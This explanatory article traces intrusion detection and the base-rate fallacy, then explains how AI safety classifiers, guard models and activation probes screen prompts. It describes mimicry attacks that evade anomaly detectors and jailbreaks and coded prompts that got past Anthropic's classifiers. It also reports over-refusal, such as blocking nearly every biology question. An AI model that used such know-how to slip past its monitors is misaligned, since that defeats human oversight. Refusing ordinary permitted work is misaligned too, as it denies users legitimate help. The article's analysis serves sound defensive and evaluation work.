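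Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between an alarm and what the analyst needs to know. As Heberlein explains, a signature comes with a description of the attack and the weakness it exploits, so the analyst can check whether the target has that weakness and where to find the fix. An anomaly alert may show only that a program did something unusual. Even a perfect anomaly detector, with no false alarms, would leave the analyst to work out which of hundreds of possible weaknesses the attacker was using and whether the attack succeeded.

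This had already hurt at least one early system, Los Alamos National Laboratory's Wisdom & Sense, which learned rules from past records and flagged departures from them. *A Historical Perspective* (2000), a textbook chapter on early detectors, reports that nobody ever used it in production, because people struggled to understand how it had built its rules and therefore to interpret its results.

Network traffic also varies far more than most people expect. Sommer and Paxson noted that it becomes steadier when averaged over hours or across many users, but averaging can hide a small attack. Networks differ from each other too. Gates and Taylor give the example of file-sharing software, which a university may regard as normal and a military site as a violation. The same detector could therefore raise few false alarms at one site and far too many at the other.

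Finally, researchers had little good data for testing. Companies rarely share recordings of their traffic, so researchers kept using the DARPA data despite its known faults.

The consequences of errors and the difficulty of explaining an alarm seem the most lasting of these reasons, because better training data would not remove either. Making alarms easier to investigate would weaken both. Sommer and Paxson still saw a place for machine learning in intrusion detection, but they advised researchers to target a narrow, well-defined kind of attack and to understand why their detector flags what it does.

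### Attackers who imitate normal activity

An attacker who knows roughly what an anomaly detector counts as normal can try to stay within it. David Wagner and Paolo Soto demonstrated this in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002). They started with an attack that a detector based on the system-call method caught, and modified it to achieve the same result without triggering an alarm.

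Prahlad Fogla and Wenke Lee studied the same problem for network traffic in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* (2006). They proved that finding the best imitation of normal traffic is computationally hard in general. This gives defenders little protection, because an attacker only needs an imitation good enough to evade detection, and Fogla and Lee's approximate methods often found one.

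To imitate normal behaviour, however, the attacker has to learn what normal looks like and give up whatever doesn't fit. If the patient thief takes fifty records a day, copying all two million would take about 110 years. The profile therefore limits the damage even though it never raises an alarm. It offers no such protection if the thief only wants the home addresses of a few particular customers.

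### What did spread

Behaviour-based detection did become common, mostly in forms that people can read and adjust, and nearly always alongside signatures. The combination is almost as old as the field. SRI International began building the Intrusion Detection Expert System (IDES) in 1985 with US Navy funding, and *A Historical Perspective* calls it the first system to use both statistical profiles and rules. *NADIR*, by Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues, describes a detector at Los Alamos that summarised each user's network activity in a weekly profile and compared it with rules written by experts. One of the first commercial products, the Computer Misuse Detection System of 1992, paired a full rule engine with what the textbook chapter calls a very simple statistical model.

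The researcher who wrote that chapter once told a research workshop that intrusion detection was more of an art than a science, and that its tools were best used to support a person's decisions. Modern products largely work this way, with the tool supporting a person who decides.

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, the main example, install a small program on each laptop and server to record events such as programs starting, files changing and connections opening. The program sends these records to a central system, which checks them against rules and statistical models. A typical rule flags a word processor that starts a command-line tool, because malicious documents often cause this and ordinary ones rarely do. An analyst can look at what happened before and after the alert and cut the computer off from the network. EDR partly addresses the complaint about unexplained alarms,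 because each alert identifies a suspicious action and includes the events around it. These products still compare files with lists of known malware.

User behaviour analytics is closer to the 1980 report's idea. It builds a profile of each account from logons, file access and other records, often compares the account with those of colleagues in similar jobs, and adds up small oddities into a risk score. The support worker's late-night export would raise the score because of its timing, its size and how it differs from colleagues' activity. AI companies can collect similar signals, such as account age and request volume.

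Rules became easier to share once security teams had a common vocabulary for them. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, published a catalogue called ATT&CK in 2015. It lists attackers' goals, such as stealing passwords or moving to another computer, and the techniques that real groups have used to achieve them. Rule writers can label each detection rule with the technique it targets, and a company can check which techniques its rules don't cover.

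Such a checklist can be misleading. In *How Does Endpoint Detection Use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024), Apurva Virkud and colleagues compared the rule sets of three commercial products with the public Sigma rules. They found that many techniques can't be turned into detection rules. When an attacker registers a domain name, for instance, nothing happens on the victim's computers. They also found that two products can both claim to cover a technique while detecting different threats.

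George Karantzas and Constantinos Patsakis independently tested a range of commercial endpoint products in *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Detection and Response Systems* (2021), using several attack routes that skilled groups might take. The products failed to prevent or record most of the attacks. Karantzas and Patsakis chose attacks that would be difficult to detect, and vendors have updated their products since, so the result shows what a capable attacker could do at the time but doesn't measure how often the products fail in ordinary use.

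Figures from real break-ins give a broader picture because they reflect all of a company's detectors together. The security firm Mandiant, which investigates intrusions for its clients, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that 57% of the organisations in its 2024 cases first learned of the break-in from someone outside, including from the attackers' own ransom notes. The median intruder had been inside for 11 days before anyone noticed. Mandiant's clients are organisations that needed help, so these figures leave out attacks that a company's own detectors stopped early.

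## Why do rare attacks make false alarms the limiting factor?

The false positive rate of "only 4.6%" that Gates and Taylor found in one paper would produce 46,000 false alarms a day on a network with a million harmless events a day. If two attacks also occur that day and the detector catches both, about one alarm in 23,000 is real.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) uses a medical test to illustrate the problem. The test is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and the disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the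 base-rate fallacy.

### The precision formula

Let *p* be the base rate, TPR the detection rate and FPR the false positive rate. Out of *N* events, *pN* are attacks, and the detector flags *pN* × TPR of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* events are harmless, and it flags (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by all flags, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

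This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alarm.

Axelsson called false alarms the limiting factor because reducing them can raise the ratio of correct flags to false ones further than detecting more attacks can. This ratio is *p* × TPR divided by (1 − *p*) × FPR. A detector that already catches half of all attacks can at most double it by catching the rest, because TPR can't exceed 100%. Cutting FPR to a tenth multiplies the ratio by ten, and cutting it to a hundredth multiplies it by a hundred.

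### Axelsson's small network

Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen workstations and users, which together produce a million audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day that leave ten records each, an estimate from an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave in system logs. So 20 records in a million belong to attacks, which makes *p* 0.00002.

| False positive rate | Precision if the detector catches every attack | Precision if it catches 70% |
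|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | 93% |

Even with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and perfect detection, a third of the alarms are false. As a rule of thumb, at least half the alarms will be false unless the false positive rate is below the base rate.

Axelsson described his probabilities as subjective because figures on real intrusions were hard to get. If the site had twenty intrusions a day instead of two, a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would give the same precision as 1 in 100,000 does in the table. That false positive rate is still far below 4.6%, so his argument would hold even if his estimate of daily intrusions were ten times too low.

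His assumption about people is harder to check. He supposed that the site had one security officer, probably with other duties, who would stop trusting the system if around half of its alarms were false. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would stop trusting it even sooner. He also cited a 1940s US Marine Corps manual that advised getting past an electronic alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

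A year later, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson compared the 1 in 100,000 requirement with published test results. Several detectors, including all those he compared that modelled user behaviour statistically to find anomalies, had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. He estimated that between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be real. The best entrant in the DARPA evaluation and some detectors based on system calls came close to the requirement. He doubted that the DARPA result would hold on a live network, because the evaluation's background traffic hardly changed between training and testing.

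### The same sum for prompts

An AI service handles far more events than Axelsson's network. Suppose 1 exchange in 100,000 contains the kind of harm a classifier is meant to catch, and the classifier has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. Out of 100 million exchanges, 1,000 are harmful. The classifier flags 950 of these and about 50,000 harmless ones, so roughly 2% of its flags are correct.

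| Base rate | Harmful exchanges in 100 million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 95 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 50,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 49,995 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 95,000 | 49,950 | 66% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 49,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 2 | 50,000,000 | 47,500,000 | 25,000 | 99.9% |

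The classifier is the same in every row. Operators rarely know which row applies to them, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates.

The base rate also depends on the type of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) combined models' refusal rates on benchmarks with how often each type of request appears in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Models refused requests for sexual content about as often as requests involving violence or extremism, but users asked for sexual content so much more often that the estimated number of harmful answers was about ten times higher. A classifier for a rare kind of misuse, such as weapons development, needs a much lower false positive rate than one for a common kind.

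### A refusal rate is not a false positive rate

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published a figure of 0.05% for one of its classifiers, but it measures something else. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a system that looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on real traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. This is a refusal rate on production traffic, which includes correct flags as well as false ones:

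refusal rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

The refusal rate is a weighted average of the detection rate and the false positive rate. As long as a classifier is more likely to flag a harmful query than a harmless one, its false positive rate can't be higher than its refusal rate. How much lower it is depends on the base rate. Suppose the refusal rate is 0.05%. If 1 query in 100,000 is harmful and the system catches 95% of those, the false positive rate is 0.049%, almost the same as the refusal rate. If 1 in 2,000 is harmful and the system catches them all, the false positive rate could be zero.

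Precision, the share of refusals that are correct, can't exceed the base rate of harmful queries divided by the refusal rate. If 1 query in 100,000 is harmful and a system refuses 0.05% of all queries, at most 2% of its refusals are correct, even if its classifier catches every harmful query.

When a system refuses far more traffic than could plausibly be harmful, its refusal rate is nearly equal to its false-alarm rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an early prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, and very few of those requests could have been about weapons. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations. This estimate is rough because it rests on about 19 conversations, and it leaves out harmless requests that Claude would have refused without the classifier.

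Anthropic sets the cybersecurity classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 with a "safety margin", which deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. It counts these blocks as false positives even though they are intentional. The biology classifier was broader still, and at launch it blocked almost every biology question. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August cut the number of flagged biology requests by about 85% in testing, while the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use material. If so, at most about 15% of the earlier flags were on material that Anthropic needed to block.

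A low average flag rate can also hide heavy blocking in one field. Fable 5 sends flagged requests to a less capable model in under 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic figures in Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that safeguards cut Fable 5's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%. A chemist may therefore run into false flags every day while most other users never see one.

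### Why test sets give flattering precision

The larger Prompt Guard 2 model had 98% precision on Liu's AgentDojo test because attacks are common in that test set. If one in 100,000 tool outputs contained an attack, and the detection and false positive rates stayed the same, only about one flag in 1,500 would be correct.

Many researchers instead report a score based on the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. As *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out, this score doesn't change with the base rate, so it is useful for comparing two detectors, but an operator can't learn from it how many flags will be false. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, deals with this by choosing a realistic base rate and calculating precision from it with the formula above.

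Small test sets can't be used to measure very low false positive rates either. At a rate of 0.05%, a detector would on average raise 0.3 false flags on Liu's 585 harmless outputs, so finding none would be little evidence that the rate is that low. A tester needs about 6,000 harmless examples without a single false flag to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%. Confirming Axelsson's rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 examples.

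Published false positive rates are often much higher than 0.05%. The smaller model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which screens prompts for harmful content, has a false positive rate of 4.3% on benchmarks. If 1 prompt in 100,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 4,300 would be correct, even if the model caught every harmful prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a prompt-injection detector that caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. On a test set that was half attacks, 55% of this detector's flags would still be correct.

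Benchmark rates may overstate the false alarms in ordinary traffic, though, because some benchmarks deliberately use harmless prompts that look harmful. When Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds, they allowed the false-positive rate to rise by up to 5 percentage points on one such benchmark, OR-Bench, but by only 0.5 points on longer conversations from WildChat. Benchmark labels can also be wrong, which may make the measured detection rate too low. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that 77% of the apparent misses its developers examined were harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful, while most of the false positives were real errors.

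### What happens after a flag

Low precision is acceptable if false flags do little harm compared with what correct flags prevent. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the example classifier raises about 53 false flags for each correct one. Blocking flagged answers is worthwhile if stopping one harmful exchange matters more than avoiding 53 unnecessary refusals. That is a reasonable judgement for help with a biological weapon, but probably not for help with a rude e-mail. If every flag led to a ban, the service would close many harmless users' accounts.

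False alarms do less harm when a flag only triggers another check. In the system from Cunningham and colleagues, a first stage that uses little compute passes about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate second stage. If the first stage passes on nearly all the harmful exchanges, they are about 18 times as common in the traffic the second stage checks as in the full traffic, which makes high precision easier to reach.

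Anthropic also uses flags to choose conversations for investigation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding. At a 1% false positive rate, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful by that standard, about 7% of flags would be correct. That would be poor for automatic blocking, but these flags don't block anything, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. Each flag comes with a priority score, so reviewers can start with the most serious cases. The stronger classifier also makes mistakes, so agreement with it only estimates real accuracy.

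Web firewalls also separate detecting from blocking. Cloudflare's *Always-on detections* (2026) explains that security teams usually run new rules in a logging-only mode first, and let each rule block requests only after checking what it would have blocked on their own traffic.

Other consequences are much more serious. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes accounts that Anthropic closed although it couldn't establish whether the research was malicious. The users had also hidden their location and the purpose of their work, so Anthropic based its decision on more than the content of their requests. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* reports that a human reviewer contacted the police about a flagged entry, and that the user now faces a criminal charge. It also describes the opposite risk. OpenAI's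 safety team had flagged a user's conversations about gun violence but didn't alert the police, because the conversations fell short of its threshold for referral. The user later carried out a mass shooting in British Columbia.

### Many events, and what counts as one

Axelsson recognised that his calculation suits quick attacks better than long ones. A masquerader who is active for weeks leaves far more than ten records, which raises the base rate and gives the detector more chances to catch the attack. If a classifier catches only 10% of harmful exchanges and an attacker sends 50, the chance of at least one flag is 99.5%, provided the misses are independent. The operator could set a high threshold, accepting a lower detection rate per exchange to get fewer false alarms. However, the misses are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker who finds wording that works will reuse it.

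Harmless users send many requests too. At a false positive rate of 0.05% per request, and again assuming independence, about 5% of harmless sessions with 100 requests would be falsely flagged at least once, as would about 39% of harmless accounts with 1,000 requests. An operator who bans accounts after one flag would therefore ban many loyal customers, which is one reason to wait for several flags from the same account.

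Axelsson's own example also changes with the unit. He grouped the million records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm a day beside two real ones. If the detector judged each record separately at the same rate, there would be ten false alarms a day and up to twenty correct ones. With all twenty, the precision would still be 67%, but the correct alarms would come from only two intrusions. An officer who investigated each intrusion once and each false alarm separately would find a real attack in two of twelve investigations.

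## How does an intent classifier for prompts work?

The simplest filter for an AI service is a list of forbidden words, which is a signature detector for prompts. If the list contains "sarin", the name of a nerve gas, the filter blocks every prompt that includes the word. It will block a history student who asks about the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground, but pass a request for the same gas under another name.

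A trained classifier learns from labelled example prompts instead of relying on the list. Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, for instance, are small language models that were fine-tuned, meaning their internal weights were adjusted until their scores matched the labels. Each classifier makes only the one distinction it was trained to make, so a developer who wants to detect something else has to collect new examples and train again.

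### Guard models with a list of categories

Guard models are language models that check prompts and answers against a list of prohibited categories, such as violent crime or self-harm. Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, is an early example. The operator gives it the category descriptions and the conversation, and it outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the violated category.

*ConsisGuard* (2026) groups Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and several others as models that output a label directly. These models are efficient and do well on many moderation tests, but they provide little evidence of how they reached a decision. Newer guard models write out their reasoning before the label. This helps a reviewer only if the reasoning determines the label, and *ConsisGuard* cites research in which models produced explanations that came after the fact or didn't fit their decisions.

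*TRACE* (August 2026) compared guard models. One series comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so an operator can trade accuracy for speed. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard reasons before it answers, and operators can add their own categories to its built-in ones. Another model also checks the reasoning that a chatbot writes before its final answer.

A guard model that reasons can still settle on an answer too early. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents ARBITER, a model trained to write out both a safe and an unsafe interpretation of a prompt before choosing between them. The training penalizes a wrong label more than clumsy wording in the reasoning. ARBITER outperformed earlier guard models, and its gains were particularly robust on material unlike its training data.

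### Models that apply a written policy

A fixed list of categories only suits operators whose rules match it. A gaming forum, for example, may allow talk of killing that a school would not. In October 2025 OpenAI released two models that anyone can download and that take the operator's rules as part of the input. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) calls them gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, after their approximate number of parameters in billions.

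In Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the operator puts the policy in the system message, which holds a model's standing instructions, and the text to judge follows. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, the main advantage is that an operator can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

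The extra training raised the larger model's F1 scores by a modest amount, about 2.5 points above the general-purpose model it came from, to 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot conversations. The smaller version did at least as well on both tests.

OpenAI also lists two drawbacks. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a model that works from the policy alone, and the reasoning takes time and computing power. OpenAI therefore recommends the approach to operators who have few examples, whose subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, and who can wait a little for a label with an explanation. In some launches, OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total compute to safety reasoning, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

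Long policies are still difficult for these models. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten general models and five guard models on 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies averaging about 20 rules each. The models had to identify every rule that a conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best model in the June test, got the complete set right in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the next and 12.9% at the hardest. The harder levels require a model to work out how rules affect each other and to apply an unfamiliar policy framework. Naming every broken rule is harder than deciding whether to block, so these figures understate how often a model would make the right blocking decision. Newer models may do better.

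Smaller models can come close to larger ones on simpler policies. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter guard model that scored an F1 of 88.2 on policies it was not trained on, compared with 88.8 for a 26-billion-parameter general model. *SingGuard* (2026) reduces computation in another way, by letting the operator choose how much reasoning the model does. Its fast mode gives a label immediately, while its slow mode checks the policy rule by rule. Its hybrid mode starts with a one-word verdict and stops there if the model is confident.

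### From a constitution to training data

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also start from written rules, but Anthropic uses the rules before training, to generate the examples that the classifiers learn from. The classifiers don't process the rules each time they score a prompt, so they keep the speed of a trained classifier. Generating the examples also avoids most of the work of collecting them by hand.

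Sharma and colleagues call the rules a constitution, and they published one for chemical weapons. Its harmful list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on them. Its much longer harmless list includes household chemicals, school laboratory work, the chemistry of fireworks, and everyday tasks such as writing a movie review.

The harmless list also includes phishing scams, counterfeit money and planning an assassination, because this classifier is only meant to detect content about chemical weapons. It would be less precise if it also reacted to every other kind of crime. A request for a phishing scam should therefore pass this classifier, and Claude's own training or another safeguard has to deal with it.

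Some harmless entries, such as "purification of natural gas" and "developing release systems for a computer program", use the same words as harmful ones. These make it harder for the classifier to classify prompts by keywords alone.

Sharma and colleagues turned the constitution into training data as follows:

1. A language model without safety training wrote prompts for the categories on both lists.
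2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers to those prompts. Another model removed accidental refusals, which would have made the data misleading.
3. Software produced variations by translating and rewording the examples or combining them with known jailbreaks, while keeping their meaning.
4. A language model generated new jailbreaks from descriptions of existing ones.
5. The developers added ordinary harmless prompts and answers, which they had collected from contractors instead of from users.

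The classifiers improved with more data, more kinds of variation and a larger underlying model. But Sharma and colleagues warn that poor training data, such as weak artificial jailbreaks or "harmless" examples close to the boundary, can make a classifier worse.

### The input and output classifiers of 2025

The 2025 system used two classifiers, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku to protect the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The input classifier processed the whole prompt and predicted a one-word verdict, and the probability of that word served as the score. The output classifier scored the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and stopped it if the score passed a threshold. The service could therefore show the answer as Claude wrote it, rather than checking the full answer first.

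Scoring an unfinished answer is difficult because each training label describes a complete one. The output classifier has to estimate, for example, from the first fifty tokens whether the whole answer will be harmful. Training compares its estimate at every position with the complete answer's label.

Once the service has stopped an answer, it can't take the decision back, so what matters in use is the highest score so far. Training on that number alone is unstable, because only the highest-scoring position then affects the weights. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from the current score to the highest one:

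*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) × (score at token *t*) + ω × (highest score up to token *t*)

The value of ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. If the scores so far are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and ω is 0.5, the value for the third token is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.45.

The output classifier also has to flag harmful answers early enough. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, it stopped 117 only after harmful information had appeared. During a public test of an earlier prototype, a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after a flag, so the protection depends on the surrounding software as well as the classifier.

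### Judging an answer together with its prompt

The 2025 output classifier had no access to the prompt, so a dangerous answer could look harmless if it used a code set up in the prompt. Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up such codes, but Cunningham and colleagues later found attacks that got past both classifiers.

Their January 2026 system uses an exchange classifier, which scores the answer in the context of the prompt. It first scores the prompt alone, then updates the score with each new batch of tokens. This required no special training because the existing input classifiers also worked well on whole exchanges. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as in the older design.

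The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing power than the two older classifiers combined. It checked answers with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model than the small internal one used in the older design. The rest of the 2026 system is largely an attempt to reduce the computing power needed.

### Linear probes

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at every one of its layers. These numbers are called activations, and a service normally discards them once the model has produced its next token. A linear probe reuses them. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

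*p* = σ(*W*ᵀψ + *b*)

Here ψ is the list of the current token's activations from all the layers. *W* is a list of weights of the same length, and *W*ᵀψ means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the products. Adding the constant *b* gives a total called the logit, which the function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose there were only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 1.5, 0.5 and 2 and a constant of −1.5. The logit would be 3 − 0.5 + 1 − 1.5 = 2, which gives a probability of 88%.

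Training a probe only means finding *W* and *b*, and leaves the protected model unchanged. Running the probe takes very little computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

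Two changes to the training made the probe much better. One of them deals with isolated spikes. A single odd token can produce a very high score in a harmless answer, so the probe averages its logits over the latest 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have −2 each, the average is about −1.4. The probability falls from over 99.9% for the single token to about 20% for the window. In live use, the service instead uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it then has to store only one number between tokens.

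The other change concerns labels. A harmful exchange may begin with several perfectly harmless sentences, but its label applies to the whole text. Ordinary training would push the probe to raise its score on those opening sentences too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight to the positions where the probe's score is highest, and almost none to positions that it scores as harmless:

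loss = Σ *w*ₜ × error(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)), where *w*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σ e^(*z̄*/τ)

Training adjusts the probe to reduce a number called the loss. The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and the error is cross-entropy, which grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong. The bottom of the fraction is the sum of the same exponential over all positions, so the weights add up to 1. The setting τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and Cunningham and colleagues used τ = 1.

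Take an exchange with just three positions and averaged logits of −3, −3 and 3. The last position gets 99.5% of the weight.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe was right to score the opening low and the end high, and the new loss is close to zero. If it is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the new loss is about three times the ordinary one. This suits the service, because a single high score anywhere blocks the answer.

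On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did best with both changes and with activations from every layer. It performed almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

### The cascade and the combined score

Cunningham and colleagues first tried to save money without a probe. They used a cascade, in which a classifier about a third the size of the main one screens exchanges first and passes on only the suspicious ones. The small classifier's threshold can be low because a flag only triggers another check.

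If running the main classifier on all traffic costs 1 unit, running the small one on all traffic costs about 1/3. The main classifier handles about 10% of traffic, which adds 0.1 and brings the total to about 0.43. The small classifier accounts for about 77% of that total, so most of the money goes on screening harmless conversations.

In the final system, a probe screens the traffic using almost no compute, and the main classifier handles only the 5.5% that the probe sends on. Total compute falls from 0.43 units to about 0.055, roughly an eighth, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

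For an exchange that the probe sends on, the system combines the two logits:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose the classifier gives a harmful exchange a logit of −1, which alone would suggest it is probably harmless, while the probe gives it 3. The combined logit is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, a 77% probability that the exchange is harmful, so the probe has corrected the classifier's mistake. The classifier can also correct the probe, as when it gives a very low score to a harmless chemistry question that the probe scores highly.

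Combining the two scores helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose the scores have random errors, each with variance *s*², and the correlation between them is ρ. The error in their average then has variance *s*²(1 + ρ)/2. If ρ is 1, the errors are always the same and averaging doesn't help. If ρ is 0.5, the variance falls by a quarter, and if ρ is 0, by half. Weights of 0.55 and 0.45 give nearly the same result as equal weights.

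Cunningham and colleagues compared how different detectors ranked the red-teaming exchanges. The probe's rankings matched the Haiku-based classifier's less closely than those of a smaller text classifier did. Adding the probe to the Haiku-based classifier also improved the results more than adding the smaller text classifier did, even though the probe takes far less compute to run. All three had learned from similar data, so the difference probably arises because the text classifiers start from the words, while the probe uses the protected model's activations. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, attackers also find it harder to manipulate those activations than the model's final answer.

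The reported gain may be slightly overstated, because Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to measure the gain. The cascade also misses any attack to which the probe gives a low score, even if the main classifier would easily have caught it, because the exchange never reaches that classifier. That is a good reason to keep the probe's threshold low. The system sends about 110 exchanges to the main classifier for every one it refuses.

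### What the two systems cost and refuse

The 2025 system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude. Nearly all of that came from checking prompts, which averaged about 19,300 tokens in the traffic Sharma and colleagues sampled, compared with about 600 for answers. Anthropic estimates that the 2026 system adds roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

To compare designs, Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 arrangement and measured the others against it:

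| System | Compute (rebuilt 2025 design = 100) | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design, with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then main classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier, and about one twenty-ninth of the compute of the rebuilt 2025 design, which needed less than the exchange classifier. Cascades and probes produced only part of this saving, because a newer model and more efficient software had already cut the main classifier's compute to about a third.

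The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a trial between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting users. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because the 0.38% counts only the refusals added to Claude's existing ones and covers only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the rate was about 1.74%.

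The 0.073% in the table is a better baseline for the 2026 system because it also covers all four kinds of weapon. Against that baseline, refusals fell by about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs, so its clearest advantage in daily operation is its lower cost.

### Moving the boundary

According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic rolled out its current filter system earlier in 2026. With Claude Fable 5 in June, it extended its classifiers to cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a prompt, the user is switched to a less capable model and notified. In the first days after the release, even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch.

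Anthropic has since adjusted what gets blocked several times, sometimes making the rules stricter and sometimes looser. In June, researchers at Amazon found a technique that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. For the August update that reduced biology flags, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution with advice from outside experts, then generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier.

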